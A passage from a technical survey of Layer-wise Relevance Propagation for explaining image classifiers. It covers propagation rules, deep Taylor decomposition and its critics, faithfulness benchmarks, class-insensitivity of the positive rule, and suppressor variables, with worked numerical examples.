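The basic rule did better than the positive rule in CaffeNet, the shallower network, and worse in VGG-16, where the gradient is noisier. The positive rule tends to highlight whatever activates the network strongly, whichever class the user asks about, and PASCAL VOC images often contain several kinds of object. With either rule used throughout, the maps for "tiger cat" and "Bernese mountain dog" on the same photograph were almost alike, while the mixture separated the two animals.

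This test assumes that the networks rely on the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this by covering either the object or everything else with the average colour. The correct class's logit fell more when they covered the object, which supports the assumption on average. But for a classifier that relies on a copyright tag, a correct map would score poorly.

No single mixture of rules suits every network. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, Samek, Arras and colleagues suggest first trying the positive rule in every hidden layer, because it has no constant to set. They used it for the image part of a model that answers questions about pictures, where it had done better in earlier tests than a mixture of epsilon and alpha-beta rules. When a task has an objective measure of explanation quality, they also propose searching over rules and constants, though the result can only be as good as the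 measure. Without such a measure, a user may choose the rules whose map looks most sensible, even though a flawed classifier should not produce a sensible-looking map. Deep Taylor decomposition narrows the choice somewhat by deriving several of these rules from explicit assumptions.

### Batch normalisation and skip connections

Many image networks also contain batch normalisation, which rescales and shifts each neuron's sum to keep training stable. During training the amounts depend on the current batch of examples. Afterwards they are fixed, and the layer computes $s_j(z_j-\mu_j)+t_j$ with constants $s_j$, $\mu_j$ and $t_j$. The user can then merge it into the layer before it by giving that layer new weights and biases:

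$$w'_{ij}=s_j\,w_{ij},\qquad b'_j=s_j(b_j-\mu_j)+t_j$$

For example, $h_2$ might have had weights of 1 and −1.5, followed by a normalisation that doubled the sum. Merging the two gives the weights 2 and −3 used above. The network's predictions stay the same, and LRP has one fewer type of layer to handle. If the normalisation comes after the ReLU, the user can merge it into the next layer instead.

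Merging makes no difference to the scores under the basic rule, as long as the shift counts as a bias, but it matters for rules that treat positive and negative weights differently. A negative $s_j$, for instance, turns evidence for a neuron into evidence against it, so only the merged weights have the correct signs for the input to the ReLU.

Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, instead pass relevance through normalisation unchanged. They mainly study ResNet, an image network in which each block adds its result to a copy of its input that skips the block. They divide relevance between the two branches in proportion to the absolute size of their values. If the skipped copy is −1 and the block adds 3, the copy gets a quarter of the relevance, whereas the basic rule would give it minus one half. This conserves relevance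 and avoids huge scores when the branches nearly cancel. But Bach and colleagues had used this division by absolute size as a counterexample, and it credits a branch that worked against the result. The maps still concentrated too much on irrelevant regions, so Otsuki and colleagues rounded the final scores to a few levels.

LRP must also pass relevance back through pooling layers, which shrink an image by summarising small patches. Average pooling is an ordinary layer with equal weights. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each patch, and the user can either give all the relevance to that value or, as Montavon does, treat the layer as average pooling in the backward pass.

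### Implementation and cost

Samek, Montavon and colleagues describe a way to compute LRP with the automatic differentiation in standard software, which avoids writing a backward pass by hand for every layer. Each layer computes a second sum with the modified weights and multiplies it by the ratio of the original sum to the modified one, treating that ratio as a constant. The layer's output is unchanged, but its gradient now follows the LRP rule. Multiplying the input by this altered gradient gives the relevance. For the gamma rule with $\gamma=1$, the altered gradients in the example are 2.6 and −0.2, and multiplying them by the inputs 2 and 1 gives the 5.2 and −0.2 found above.

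An explanation therefore takes one forward pass and about one backward pass, however many pixels the image has. Samek, Montavon and colleagues measured the speed on a graphics processor. LRP produced 204 explanations per second for VGG-16 and 189 for ResNet-50. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over many altered versions of the input, produced 5.8 and 8.7 with 25 evaluations per image. Covering the image patch by patch and rerunning the network each time produced about 2 to 4. LRP's speed makes it practical to compute a relevance map for every image in a large dataset.

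## Justifying the rules: deep Taylor decomposition and its critics

Conservation does not determine which propagation rule to use, and Bach and colleagues had no theory for choosing one. Montavon, Bach and colleagues looked for a mathematical model from which the rules would follow, and proposed deep Taylor decomposition in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*. The paper appeared as a preprint in December 2015 and in *Pattern Recognition* in 2017, and researchers have often cited the method since as the theoretical foundation of LRP.

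### Root points

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by a linear one around a chosen point $\tilde x$:

$$f(x)\approx f(\tilde x)+\sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{\tilde x}\,(x_i-\tilde x_i)$$

A root point $\tilde x$ is a point where the function is zero. In a Taylor expansion around it, the sum of the first-order terms alone approximates the output. Each term belongs to a single input, so it can serve as that input's relevance. For a network that detects buildings, Montavon and colleagues imagine a root point that is the same photograph with the building blurred out. The two pictures differ only where the building stood, so only those pixels receive relevance.

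A function usually has many root points, and the relevance scores depend on which one the user picks. Montavon and colleagues prefer a root close to the input. For a whole network, finding the nearest one takes a slow search that may fail. The linear approximation can also be poor, as Samek and colleagues illustrate with the function $f(x,y)=xy$. Both gradients are zero at the origin, so an expansion around the origin gives neither input any relevance, however large the product is. Montavon and colleagues showed in 2017 that in a ReLU network without biases, a root point very close to the origin makes the expansion exact. But the scores are then gradient times input, which is noisy.

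Deep Taylor decomposition treats the relevance of each neuron as a function of the activations in the layer below and expands that function rather than the whole network at once. Repeating this layer by layer carries the relevance down to the input.

### From root points to rules

The derivation starts with a network that has one layer of ReLU neurons, no positive biases, and an output that is the sum of the neurons' activations. The output is zero only if the activations add up to zero, and ReLU activations cannot be negative, so the only possible root point is the one where all of them are zero. The gradient of a sum is 1 for every term. Each neuron's relevance is therefore its own activation:

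$$R_j=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_i x_iw_{ij}+b_j\Big)$$

The next expansion divides $R_j$ among the inputs. Its root points are the inputs at which the sum inside the neuron is exactly zero, and these form a whole plane. To pick one, Montavon and colleagues start at the actual input and move in a straight line, with a direction $v$, until they reach the plane. Writing $z_j$ for the neuron's sum including the bias, they arrive at

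$$\tilde x_i=x_i-\frac{z_j}{\sum_k v_kw_{kj}}\,v_i$$

While the neuron is on, its gradient with respect to input $i$ is the weight $w_{ij}$. Multiplying the weight by $x_i-\tilde x_i$ gives the share of input $i$:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{v_iw_{ij}}{\sum_k v_kw_{kj}}\,R_j$$

The bias term does not appear in this formula and only affects how far the search has to go. Choosing a propagation rule therefore amounts to choosing a search direction.

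If the inputs are themselves ReLU activations, the layer can never receive a root point with negative values. Montavon and colleagues avoid such points by shrinking only the inputs with positive weights, all by the same proportion. If these inputs shrank to zero, the neuron's sum would contain only non-negative inputs multiplied by negative weights, plus a bias that is at most zero. The sum could not be above zero, so the search must meet a root point on the way. The direction is $v_i=x_i$ where the weight is positive and $v_i=0$ elsewhere, and substituting it into the formula gives the positive rule.

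Other kinds of input lead to other rules. For pixels, the search moves each value towards its lower or upper limit, whichever lowers the neuron's sum, and this gives the pixel rule. If an input can be any real number, the search can take the shortest path to the plane. This gives the $w^2$ rule, which divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights.

The neuron $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-3x_2)$ from the earlier example shows how much the decomposition depends on the direction of the root point search. With $x_1=2$ and $x_2=1$, its activation is 1, and all the root points below lie on the line $2x_1=3x_2$.

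| Rule | Movement from the input (2, 1) | Root point | Split of the activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Straight to the origin | (0, 0) | 4 and −3 |
| Gamma, $\gamma=1$ | Both inputs shrink, $x_1$ at twice the rate | (1.2, 0.8) | 1.6 and −0.6 |
| Positive | Only $x_1$ shrinks | (1.5, 1) | 1 and 0 |
| Pixel, range 0 to 3 | $x_1$ falls towards 0, $x_2$ rises towards 3 | (1.8, 1.2) | 0.4 and 0.6 |
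| $w^2$ | Shortest way | (1.85, 1.23) | 0.31 and 0.69 |

Samek and colleagues use this picture to explain how the rules behave. The basic rule has its root point at the origin, far from the actual input, and they argue that this brings irrelevant factors into the explanation and makes it noisy. The epsilon rule expands around a point part of the way to the origin, where the neuron still has some relevance, and the stabiliser absorbs that remainder.

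According to the same chapter, there is no such derivation for the flat rule, or for the alpha-beta rule with any setting other than $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$. The mixture of rules that scored best in the localisation test of Kohlbrenner and colleagues used both, with $\alpha=2$, so the theory does not cover all the rules that work well.

### Relevance as activation times a constant

In a deeper network, a hidden neuron's relevance also depends on everything above it, and there is no simple formula to expand. Montavon and colleagues replace it with an approximation:

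$$R_j\approx a_j\,c_j,\qquad c_j>0\ \text{constant}$$

If the layer above used the positive rule, then $R_j$ is exactly $a_j$ times a factor, and the factor is a sum over the neurons that $j$ feeds:

$$c_j=\sum_k \frac{w_{jk}^+}{\sum_{j'}a_{j'}w_{j'k}^+}\,R_k$$

The factor changes with the activations, but Samek and colleagues argue that the two nested sums weaken this dependence enough that treating the factor as constant is reasonable. A neuron's relevance is then the output of an ordinary ReLU neuron times a constant. The constant cancels in the derivation above, so the same rules apply in every layer.

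The approximation can be rough in a small network. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the example were hidden neurons, the positive rule would give $x_1$ a factor of 2. Lowering $x_1$ from 2 to 1.6 does not switch off any neuron, but the factor falls to 1.25. Such changes should affect the factor less in large layers, although the argument does not bound the error.

Montavon and colleagues also tried a more careful version, training an extra model to predict the relevance of hidden neurons. They tested both versions on pairs of handwritten digits, where the network had to output 100 if one of the digits was between 0 and 3, and zero otherwise. The two versions gave maps of similar quality, while expanding the whole network around its nearest root lost much of the relevance. On photographs, the method gave similar maps for two quite different networks without any constants to tune. But in the supplement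 to the preprint, they report that the older LRP rules, with constants chosen for each network, gave sharper maps and put less relevance on irrelevant parts of the image. They left the reason to future work.

### The objections of Sixt and Landgraf

By 2022, supporters of LRP were presenting the theory as a reason to trust the maps. An overview that Samek wrote with Holzinger and others praised "its theoretical underpinning making it a trustworthy and robust explanation method". Sixt and Landgraf (2022), who worked at Freie Universität Berlin, outside the LRP group, examined the theory in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*. Two years earlier, in *When Explanations Lie*, they and Granz had found that the maps of deep Taylor decomposition and several related methods did not depend on the parameters of a network's later layers. Sixt and Landgraf wanted to know whether the theory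 could account for this.

Sixt and Landgraf first ask where root points may lie. The gradient of a ReLU network is constant within a region around the input and changes abruptly when a neuron switches on or off. A first-order expansion is exact inside this linear region, but outside it the gradient may be completely different and the error has no bound. A root point therefore has to lie in the same linear region as the input. The same condition applies when working layer by layer, because the relevance of a lower layer contains the gradients of all the layers above it. Sixt and Landgraf prove that the permitted region for a layer's root points is never larger than the linear region of the network from that layer upwards. The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, so each may be tiny. This weakens the original reason for working layer by layer, which was that root points would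 be easier to find.

Their next two results concern how a root point changes when the input changes. Let $g_i$ be the gradient arriving from above at hidden neuron $i$, and let $\tilde a_i(a)$ be the coordinate of the root point for that neuron, which may depend on all the activations $a$ in its layer. The neuron's relevance is

$$R_i(a)=g_i\,\big(a_i-\tilde a_i(a)\big)$$

To pass this on to the layer below, the theory expands it again, and the expansion needs its derivative:

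$$\frac{\partial R_i}{\partial a_k}=g_i\left(\delta_{ik}-\frac{\partial \tilde a_i}{\partial a_k}\right)$$

Here $\delta_{ik}$ is 1 if $i=k$ and 0 otherwise. If the root point stays fixed when the activations change slightly, the last term is zero and only the gradient $g_i$ remains. The same happens in every layer, so the recursion becomes ordinary backpropagation. Each input's relevance is its gradient times its distance from the root point, apart from any relevance that remains at the root point itself. With a root point at zero, this is gradient times input. Using a fixed root point for each linear region would be valid and need little compute, but it reproduces the method that the theory was meant to improve on.

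If the root point depends on the activations, the derivative $\partial\tilde a_i/\partial a_k$ enters the result. The theory restricts where the root point lies but not the value of this derivative. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that a suitable choice of the derivative can justify any explanation.

The network from the earlier example is small enough to show this. It has $h_1=x_1+x_2=3$, $h_2=2x_1-3x_2=1$ and $f=h_1+2h_2=5$, and the root point for its output layer is $(0,0)$. Now replace the first coordinate of this root point by

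$$\tilde h_1=k\,(3h_2-h_1)$$

where $k$ is any number. For the input in question, $3h_2-h_1$ is $3-3=0$, so the root point is still $(0,0)$ and the hidden neurons still have relevance 3 and 2. But the relevance of $h_1$, as a function of the activations, is now $h_1-k(3h_2-h_1)$. In terms of the inputs this equals

$$(1-5k)\,x_1+(1+10k)\,x_2$$

Expanding this function and the unchanged $2h_2$ around the origin gives $x_1$ a relevance of $10-10k$ and $x_2$ a relevance of $10k-5$. The two always add up to 5, but changing $k$ can produce any split between them. With $k=0$ they are the basic rule's 10 and −5. With $k=1$ all the relevance goes to $x_2$, although setting $x_2$ to zero would double the output.

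Montavon and colleagues would have grounds to reject this particular root point. They want each root point to have zero relevance and to be a possible input to its layer, and the moving point above meets neither condition for slightly different activations. If both conditions also had to hold for neighbouring inputs, the origin would be the only choice in the output layer. But in lower layers they usually leave a large part of a plane to choose from, and the theory gives no principle for choosing among its points. So "any explanation" may be too strong for the theory as Montavon and colleagues used it, but the theory still doesn't single out one explanation. Sixt and Landgraf contrast it with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, which is the only method that satisfies a certain set of four axioms.

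They also considered replacing ReLU with a smooth function, which would remove the boundaries between regions. But each expansion would then add another order of derivatives, so a network with $n$ layers would need $n$th-order derivatives, whose behaviour nobody understands well.

The last objection is empirical. The practical rules rest on the constant-factor approximation, which includes no check that a root point lies in the same linear region as the input. Sixt and Landgraf built a network with three layers of ten neurons, random weights and no positive biases, and computed the root points for 1,000 random inputs. They then compared the network's gradients at each root point and at the input, which must be equal if the two points share a linear region. For the gamma rule with $\gamma=1$, the gradients matched in only 38.7% of cases, and none of the four rules they tested reached 100%.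 In 13.85% of cases, moving to the gamma rule's root point left the network's output unchanged, so that root point could not explain the output.

The experiment used a tiny, untrained network. Sixt and Landgraf reply that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim and that larger networks have more linear regions for root points to fall into. The experiment shows that the rules break a condition of the theory, but it does not measure how much this distorts the maps. In their chapter, Samek and colleagues describe a weaker condition. They expand the approximated neuron instead of the true relevance function. Because that neuron is linear wherever it is active, its root point only has to lie on the active side. The remaining disagreement is about the factor $c_j$, which Sixt and Landgraf accept may be roughly constant within one linear region, but the root points often lie outside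 that region.

### Learning root points from data

Members of the Berlin group had noticed the free choice of root points years earlier. In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) stated that infinitely many rules are compatible with deep Taylor decomposition. They proposed using the data to choose among them, and called the resulting method PatternAttribution. Müller and researchers at Google Brain were among the co-authors.

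Their argument begins with a linear model. Suppose that a quantity $y$ affects only the first of two inputs, and that a disturbance $\epsilon$ adds the same amount to both:

$$x_1=y+\epsilon,\qquad x_2=\epsilon$$

Suppose $x_1$ is $y$ plus a disturbance and $x_2$ is the disturbance alone, so a model can recover $y$ by computing $x_1-x_2$. If $y$ is 0.5 and the disturbance is 2, the inputs are 2.5 and 2, and the basic rule gives them relevance scores of 2.5 and −2. These scores consist mostly of the disturbance, which cancels out when they are added. Kindermans and colleagues hold that the correct scores are 0.5 and 0, because only the first input carries information about $y$. On their view, the right root point for deep Taylor decomposition is the disturbance itself, $(2,2)$.

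To find such points, they require that what remains of the input after removing the signal should contain no linear information about the neuron's output. For a linear neuron, this fixes the direction in which the signal varies:

$$a=\frac{\mathrm{cov}[x,y]}{\sigma_y^2}$$

In the example the disturbance is independent of $y$, so the formula gives the correct direction, $(1,0)$. For ReLU neurons, Kindermans and colleagues estimate separate directions for positive and negative sums. The backward pass then uses the weights multiplied by the direction for positive sums. Estimating the directions for VGG-16 from half of the ImageNet training images took three to four hours on four graphics processors. After that, an explanation takes no more computation than a backward pass.

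They tested the maps by covering patches of 9 by 9 pixels with their average colour, starting with the most relevant, and measuring how fast the network lost confidence in its prediction. Confidence fell fastest, by a wide margin, with the two-direction version. The simpler version with one direction per neuron did worse than the basic rule, even though it solves the linear example perfectly, so a method that is correct for linear models does not necessarily give better maps for a deep network.

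The linear example is also open to dispute. The model uses $x_2$, and setting it to zero would raise the output from 0.5 to 2.5. A relevance of −2 describes this dependence accurately, while a relevance of 0 reflects where in the data the information about $y$ lies. Someone checking whether a classifier relies on a copyright tag needs to know the model's dependence. Learning the root points also did not make the maps sensitive to the later layers, since Sixt and colleagues, in their later critique, include PatternAttribution among the methods whose maps ignored those layers.

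### Theory as a guide, tests as the judge

The Berlin group seems not to have published a direct reply to Sixt and Landgraf. Its position is clearest in the chapter by Samek and colleagues, which predates the critique. They call the link to deep Taylor decomposition a strength of LRP, mainly because it helps in designing rules for different kinds of layer. They also write that there is no accepted mathematical definition of an explanation and no agreed list of axioms, and they do not try to supply one. They judge whether an explanation is faithful by altering the features it marks as relevant and seeing how the prediction changes.

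This is a significant concession, because if tests decide which rule is right, deriving a rule from a root point is not evidence that its maps are correct. The derivation can still suggest rules worth trying. Sixt and Landgraf object that the method leaves the choice of root points to the user, and they quote the 2019 overview of LRP, which advises asking people which explanation they find most understandable.

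Researchers continued to use deep Taylor decomposition after the critique. *Unlocking Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Autoencoders* (2023) presents it as the way to derive rules that LRP's designers had found by trial and error. Later work on transformers has also used Taylor expansions, for example to derive a rule for softmax.

Sixt and Landgraf also recommend using several tests together with user studies, and one of their own experiments shows that a single test can mislead. Arras, Osman and Samek had used a benchmark of questions about pictures of simple objects, where the location of the object each question concerns is known, and found that the positive rule highlighted the right objects well. Sixt and Landgraf trained a network of the same kind, which answered 93.47% of the questions correctly, and compared maps for 1,000 cases. The maps hardly changed when they asked for an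 explanation of a wrong answer instead of the right one, but changed considerably when they changed the question. They attribute this to the network's design, which combines the question with the features of every part of the image before the final layers, so the object the question concerns stands out whichever answer is being explained. The maps therefore passed a test of location, but would not have revealed a change to the final layers that made the network answer "sphere" instead of "cube".

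## Testing whether a relevance map is faithful

A relevance map is faithful if its scores match how the output changes when the parts of the input it marks are altered. Nobody knows the correct scores for a real network, so every test measures a substitute for them, and a map can do well on the substitute and still be wrong.

### Perturbation curves

Bach and colleagues tested LRP on handwritten digits by flipping pixels between black and white, starting with the most relevant. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) extended this "pixel flipping" to colour photographs. They ranked patches of 9 by 9 pixels by relevance, replaced them one by one with random colours, and recorded the class score $f$ after each step.

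Replacing the most relevant patches first gives the MoRF curve, which should fall quickly if the map is good. Replacing the least relevant patches first gives the LeRF curve, which should stay high for a long time. If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ of $L$ replacements, two averages summarise the curves:

$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle\sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x)-f\big(x^{(k)}_{\mathrm{MoRF}}\big)\Big\rangle,\qquad \mathrm{ABPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle\sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(k)}_{\mathrm{LeRF}}\big)-f\big(x^{(k)}_{\mathrm{MoRF}}\big)\Big\rangle$$

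The angle brackets stand for the mean over all test images. AOPC is the area over the MoRF curve, and ABPC is the area between the two curves. Higher values are better for both.

The small network used earlier to compare propagation rules had inputs 2 and 1 and an output of 5. All the rules ranked $x_1$ above $x_2$. Setting $x_1$ to zero first takes the output from 5 to 1 and then to 0, while the opposite order takes it from 5 to 10 and then to 0. AOPC and ABPC are both 3 for every rule, because pixel flipping tests only the order of the scores. The scores themselves differed: the basic rule gave the inputs 10 and −5, and the positive rule gave them 4 and 1.

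Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images from each of three collections and replaced 100 patches per image, or 15.7% of the image's area. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections. Deconvolution, an earlier method that runs a network's filters backwards, came second. Maps of the gradient's size scored lowest, and on one collection they scored below a random ordering of patches.

The main weakness of the test is that a photograph with patches of coloured noise is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the network handles such images badly rather than because the replaced patches held evidence. Samek and colleagues compared four replacements. Blurring a patch or filling it with an average colour lowered the score only slowly, and they concluded that these methods removed too little information. Random colours gave a much larger ABPC, but the LeRF curve also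 fell faster, which suggests that part of the drop came from the noise itself.

One remedy is to retrain the network on the altered images, as Hooker and colleagues did in a test called Remove and Retrain. Sixt and colleagues note that integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (which drops negative values during the backward pass) both did worse on this test than a random ranking of pixels. However, retraining produces a different network from the one whose decision the map explained.

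### Benchmarks with a known answer

Another approach is to build a task in which the relevant part of the image is known. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, generated 10,000 pictures, each showing three to ten simple 3D objects on a grey surface, and paired them with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The program that drew the pictures also recorded which pixels belong to which object, so each of the 39,761 simple questions has an exact mask of the object it concerns.

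Mass accuracy is the share of the total relevance that falls inside the mask. Rank accuracy is the fraction of the K highest-scoring pixels that fall inside the mask, where K is the number of pixels in the mask. The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and the scores are calculated only for those.

| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 |
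| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Grad-CAM (a coarse map from the last convolution) | 0.09 | 0.17 |

These are best-case figures. Arras and colleagues tried several variants of each method and ten ways of combining the colour channels, then reported the best combination on the same questions they had used to choose it. The scores depended heavily on this choice. Integrated gradients, for example, scored only 0.27 when it started from a black image, as originally recommended. LRP did best with the positive rule in the hidden layers and the pixel rule at the input, and very poorly with the epsilon rule throughout. Someone with an ordinary classifier has no masks for choosing the best settings.

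The benchmark also assumes that the network relies on the object in question. Arras and colleagues checked this with questions about colour, which only the object itself shows, and LRP's mass accuracy was 0.87. The masks leave out shadows, which a network could use to recognise a shape. The assumption is still much safer here than with photographs, where the background often reveals the answer.

### One pattern for every class

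The positive rule won this benchmark, but it also faces the strongest empirical criticism of LRP, which is that the rule's maps barely depend on the network's later layers or on the class. Sixt and colleagues gave a mathematical reason for this.

Under the positive rule, each neuron divides its relevance into shares that are never negative and add up to one. A table of these shares forms a matrix for each layer, with one column per neuron in the layer above. The backward pass multiplies the starting relevance by one such matrix after another. Suppose that every layer has two neurons and the same matrix:

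$$Z=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.2\\0.1&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

The first neuron passes 90% of its relevance to the first neuron in the layer below, and the second passes only 20% of its relevance to that neuron. One class could start the backward pass with all its relevance on the upper layer's first neuron, and another class with all of it on the second.

| Layers passed | Share of first input, class A | Share of first input, class B |
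|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.781 | 0.438 |
| 10 | 0.676 | 0.648 |

Each layer multiplies the gap by 0.7, and both classes approach two thirds. Each step mixes the columns in positive proportions, so the results can only move closer together. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix whose columns all point in the same direction. The pattern at the bottom is then the same whatever relevance enters at the top, and only its overall scale can differ, which scaling the map for display removes. The map can still look sensible, because the shares depend on the activations and therefore on the image.

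Negative shares prevent the collapse. If the columns are $(1.1,-0.1)$ and $(-0.2,1.2)$, the gap between the classes grows by 30% per layer and is almost 14 times as large after ten layers. This growth keeps the basic rule sensitive to the class, but it also amplifies noise.

Sixt and colleagues tested the prediction on 200 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They compared the maps for the correct class and a random class using SSIM, an image similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. SSIM was very close to 1 for the methods that collapse and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. They also sent random relevance vectors backwards through the networks and measured the cosine similarity of the results. It was at least 0.99 for all the modified backpropagation methods except the basic rule and DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those for a reference input. The alpha-beta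 rule with the popular setting $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ also reached at least 0.99. Stronger negative weighting weakened the collapse in VGG-16 but gave noisy maps.

#### Mixed rules and contrastive maps

The Berlin group had noticed the insensitivity to class before this paper, and Kohlbrenner and colleagues had recommended mixed rules partly for that reason. With the basic or epsilon rule in the top layers, the relevance that reaches the convolutions differs between classes. Sixt and colleagues accept that this changes VGG-16's maps, but argue that the collapse then begins in the convolutions. The top layers can make one region brighter than another but cannot change which details stand out within it. Sixt and Landgraf give the example of a last convolution with 8 by 8 positions, where the top layers can only rescale the map on an 8 by 8 grid. In ResNet-50, which has a single dense layer at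 the top, mixing rules did not prevent the collapse.

A coarse grid may be enough to show whether a classifier used the horse or the copyright tag, but it is not enough to show which feature of the horse mattered.

Contrastive LRP, by Gu and colleagues, subtracts a map for all the other classes from the map for the chosen class. In the example above, this leaves 0.028 for the first input and −0.028 for the second. The subtraction shows the remaining difference but cannot recover differences that the lower layers have averaged out. A contrastive version of the positive rule puts negative shares into the last layer only, so Sixt and colleagues expect its maps to become insensitive again if more dense layers are added after it.

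#### The dispute over the benchmark

Arras and colleagues could not confirm the problem in their own 12-layer network and suggested that it might appear only in very deep networks. That explanation is doubtful because Sixt and colleagues had found an almost complete collapse in a six-layer network.

The good benchmark scores are compatible with the collapse because the map depends on the question but not on the answer, as Sixt and Landgraf found when they rebuilt the experiment. Arras and colleagues note that ordinary classifiers process an image identically for all classes until the last layer. They conclude that similar maps for different classes are unsurprising and that class sensitivity may be a slightly overstated goal. Their description of the network is fair, but a user who asks "why cat and not dog?" still needs a map that distinguishes the two classes. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors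 in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes reading such maps as the input information that a decision uses, not as scores for the inputs.

### What randomisation tests measure

Sixt and colleagues also used the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues (2018). This test involves replacing the network's trained weights with random ones, from the top layer down, and checking whether the map changes. If the map looks the same even though the output is now meaningless, it cannot have explained the output.

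Members of the Berlin group answered in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022). They had noticed that LRP and guided backpropagation did badly on the randomisation checks but clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients in tests that blurred the patches each method ranked most relevant. They offered two explanations for this discrepancy.

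The first concerns the similarity index. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so the index is close to zero and the test counts this as an excellent result. Gradient maps are noisy, and they benefit.

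The other explanation is that randomising the top of a network leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a plain lake surface, no weights above them can make the lake relevant. In ResNet-34, randomising one layer near the top left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, because the skip connection carried most of the signal past that layer. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. A theorem in the paper shows that if one group of activations is ten times as strong as another of equal size and raises a neuron's sum, the weaker group has about a 3% chance of raising it more under random weights. A faithful map should therefore keep some of its structure when the top layers are randomised.

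Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomisation test can show whether randomisation has any effect on a map, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass. They do not dispute that maps should change when the weights do, and they concede that covering parts of an image is also an imperfect criterion.

Their reply weakens the case for ranking methods by randomisation scores, but it does not answer the main criticism. Comparing the relevance maps for two classes does not alter the trained network, and neither does propagating random relevance backwards through it. The theorem about matrix products does not depend on SSIM. Their demonstration with VGG-16 also combined rules, using the basic rule in the dense layers, so it provides little support for the positive rule on its own.

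### Suppressor variables

A map that passes all these tests may still mislead someone who wants to learn about the world from it. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of example as PatternAttribution. The input $x_1=z+\eta$ contains signal and noise, $x_2=\eta$ contains only the noise, and the model $f=x_1-x_2$ recovers the signal exactly. Here $x_2$ is a suppressor variable, an input that carries no information about the target on its own and improves predictions only by helping to remove noise from another input. With a signal of 1 and noise of 3, the basic rule still gives $x_2$ a relevance score of −3, while $x_1$ gets 4.

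A model's weights describe how to extract the signal, and they differ from the pattern that the signal leaves in the data. Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014 to compute the pattern of a linear model by multiplying its weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs. If $z$ has variance 1 and $\eta$ has variance $v$, this gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}1+v&v\\v&v\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

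The pattern assigns nothing to $x_2$, whatever the amount of noise.

Pixel flipping cannot distinguish an informative input from a suppressor. For a noisier version of the example, Wilming and colleagues derived how much the squared error of the best linear classifier rises when one input is removed. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, their formulas give an increase of 1.02 for the informative input and 0.25 for the suppressor. Removing either input increases the error, so a map that marks the suppressor as relevant will pass the test. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports that many popular explanation methods also did poorly on synthetic data with known suppressors.

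Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, list LRP, deep Taylor decomposition, integrated gradients, LIME and Shapley values among the methods that can give a non-zero score to an input with no statistical association with the target. In their example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct for this. A doctor who sees a high score for age could wrongly infer that age is a risk factor. They argue that a score can support scientific discovery or help diagnose faulty data only if a non-zero value implies a statistical association between the input and the target.

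The requirement is reasonable for discovery but too strict for checking a model. In the PatternAttribution example, the negative score correctly reflects how the output depends on $x_2$ when $x_1$ stays fixed. But if the noise changes, both inputs move together and the output stays at 1. The disagreement is about which of these changes an explanation should describe, and conservation does not resolve it. For the copyright tag, this means a bright spot on the map does not yet prove that the model uses the tag as a sign of horses. The user also has to count how often the tag appears with each class.

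### General limits on attribution

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that any complete and linear attribution method can fail to beat random guessing about a model's behaviour, including whether the model relies on a spurious feature. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output, measured against a baseline, and linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. Integrated gradients and the Shapley-based method SHAP have both properties.

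Conservation makes LRP complete, apart from what biases and stabilisers absorb, but not all its rules are linear. If a network outputs $f_1-f_2$ with $f_1=3$ and $f_2=1$, a linear method must assign the two parts 3 and −1, while the gamma rule with $\gamma=1$ assigns them 2.4 and −0.4. The theorem therefore does not directly cover LRP with such rules, though this does not guarantee that they do better. Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define the task first, and find that running the model many times on altered inputs can then beat more complex methods.

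*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows, with a computer-checked proof, that no importance ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, equally good models may rely on either, so a ranking that is faithful to each model changes from one training run to the next. An LRP map can still be valid for one particular network, but a single map is weak evidence about which of two correlated inputs matters in the data.

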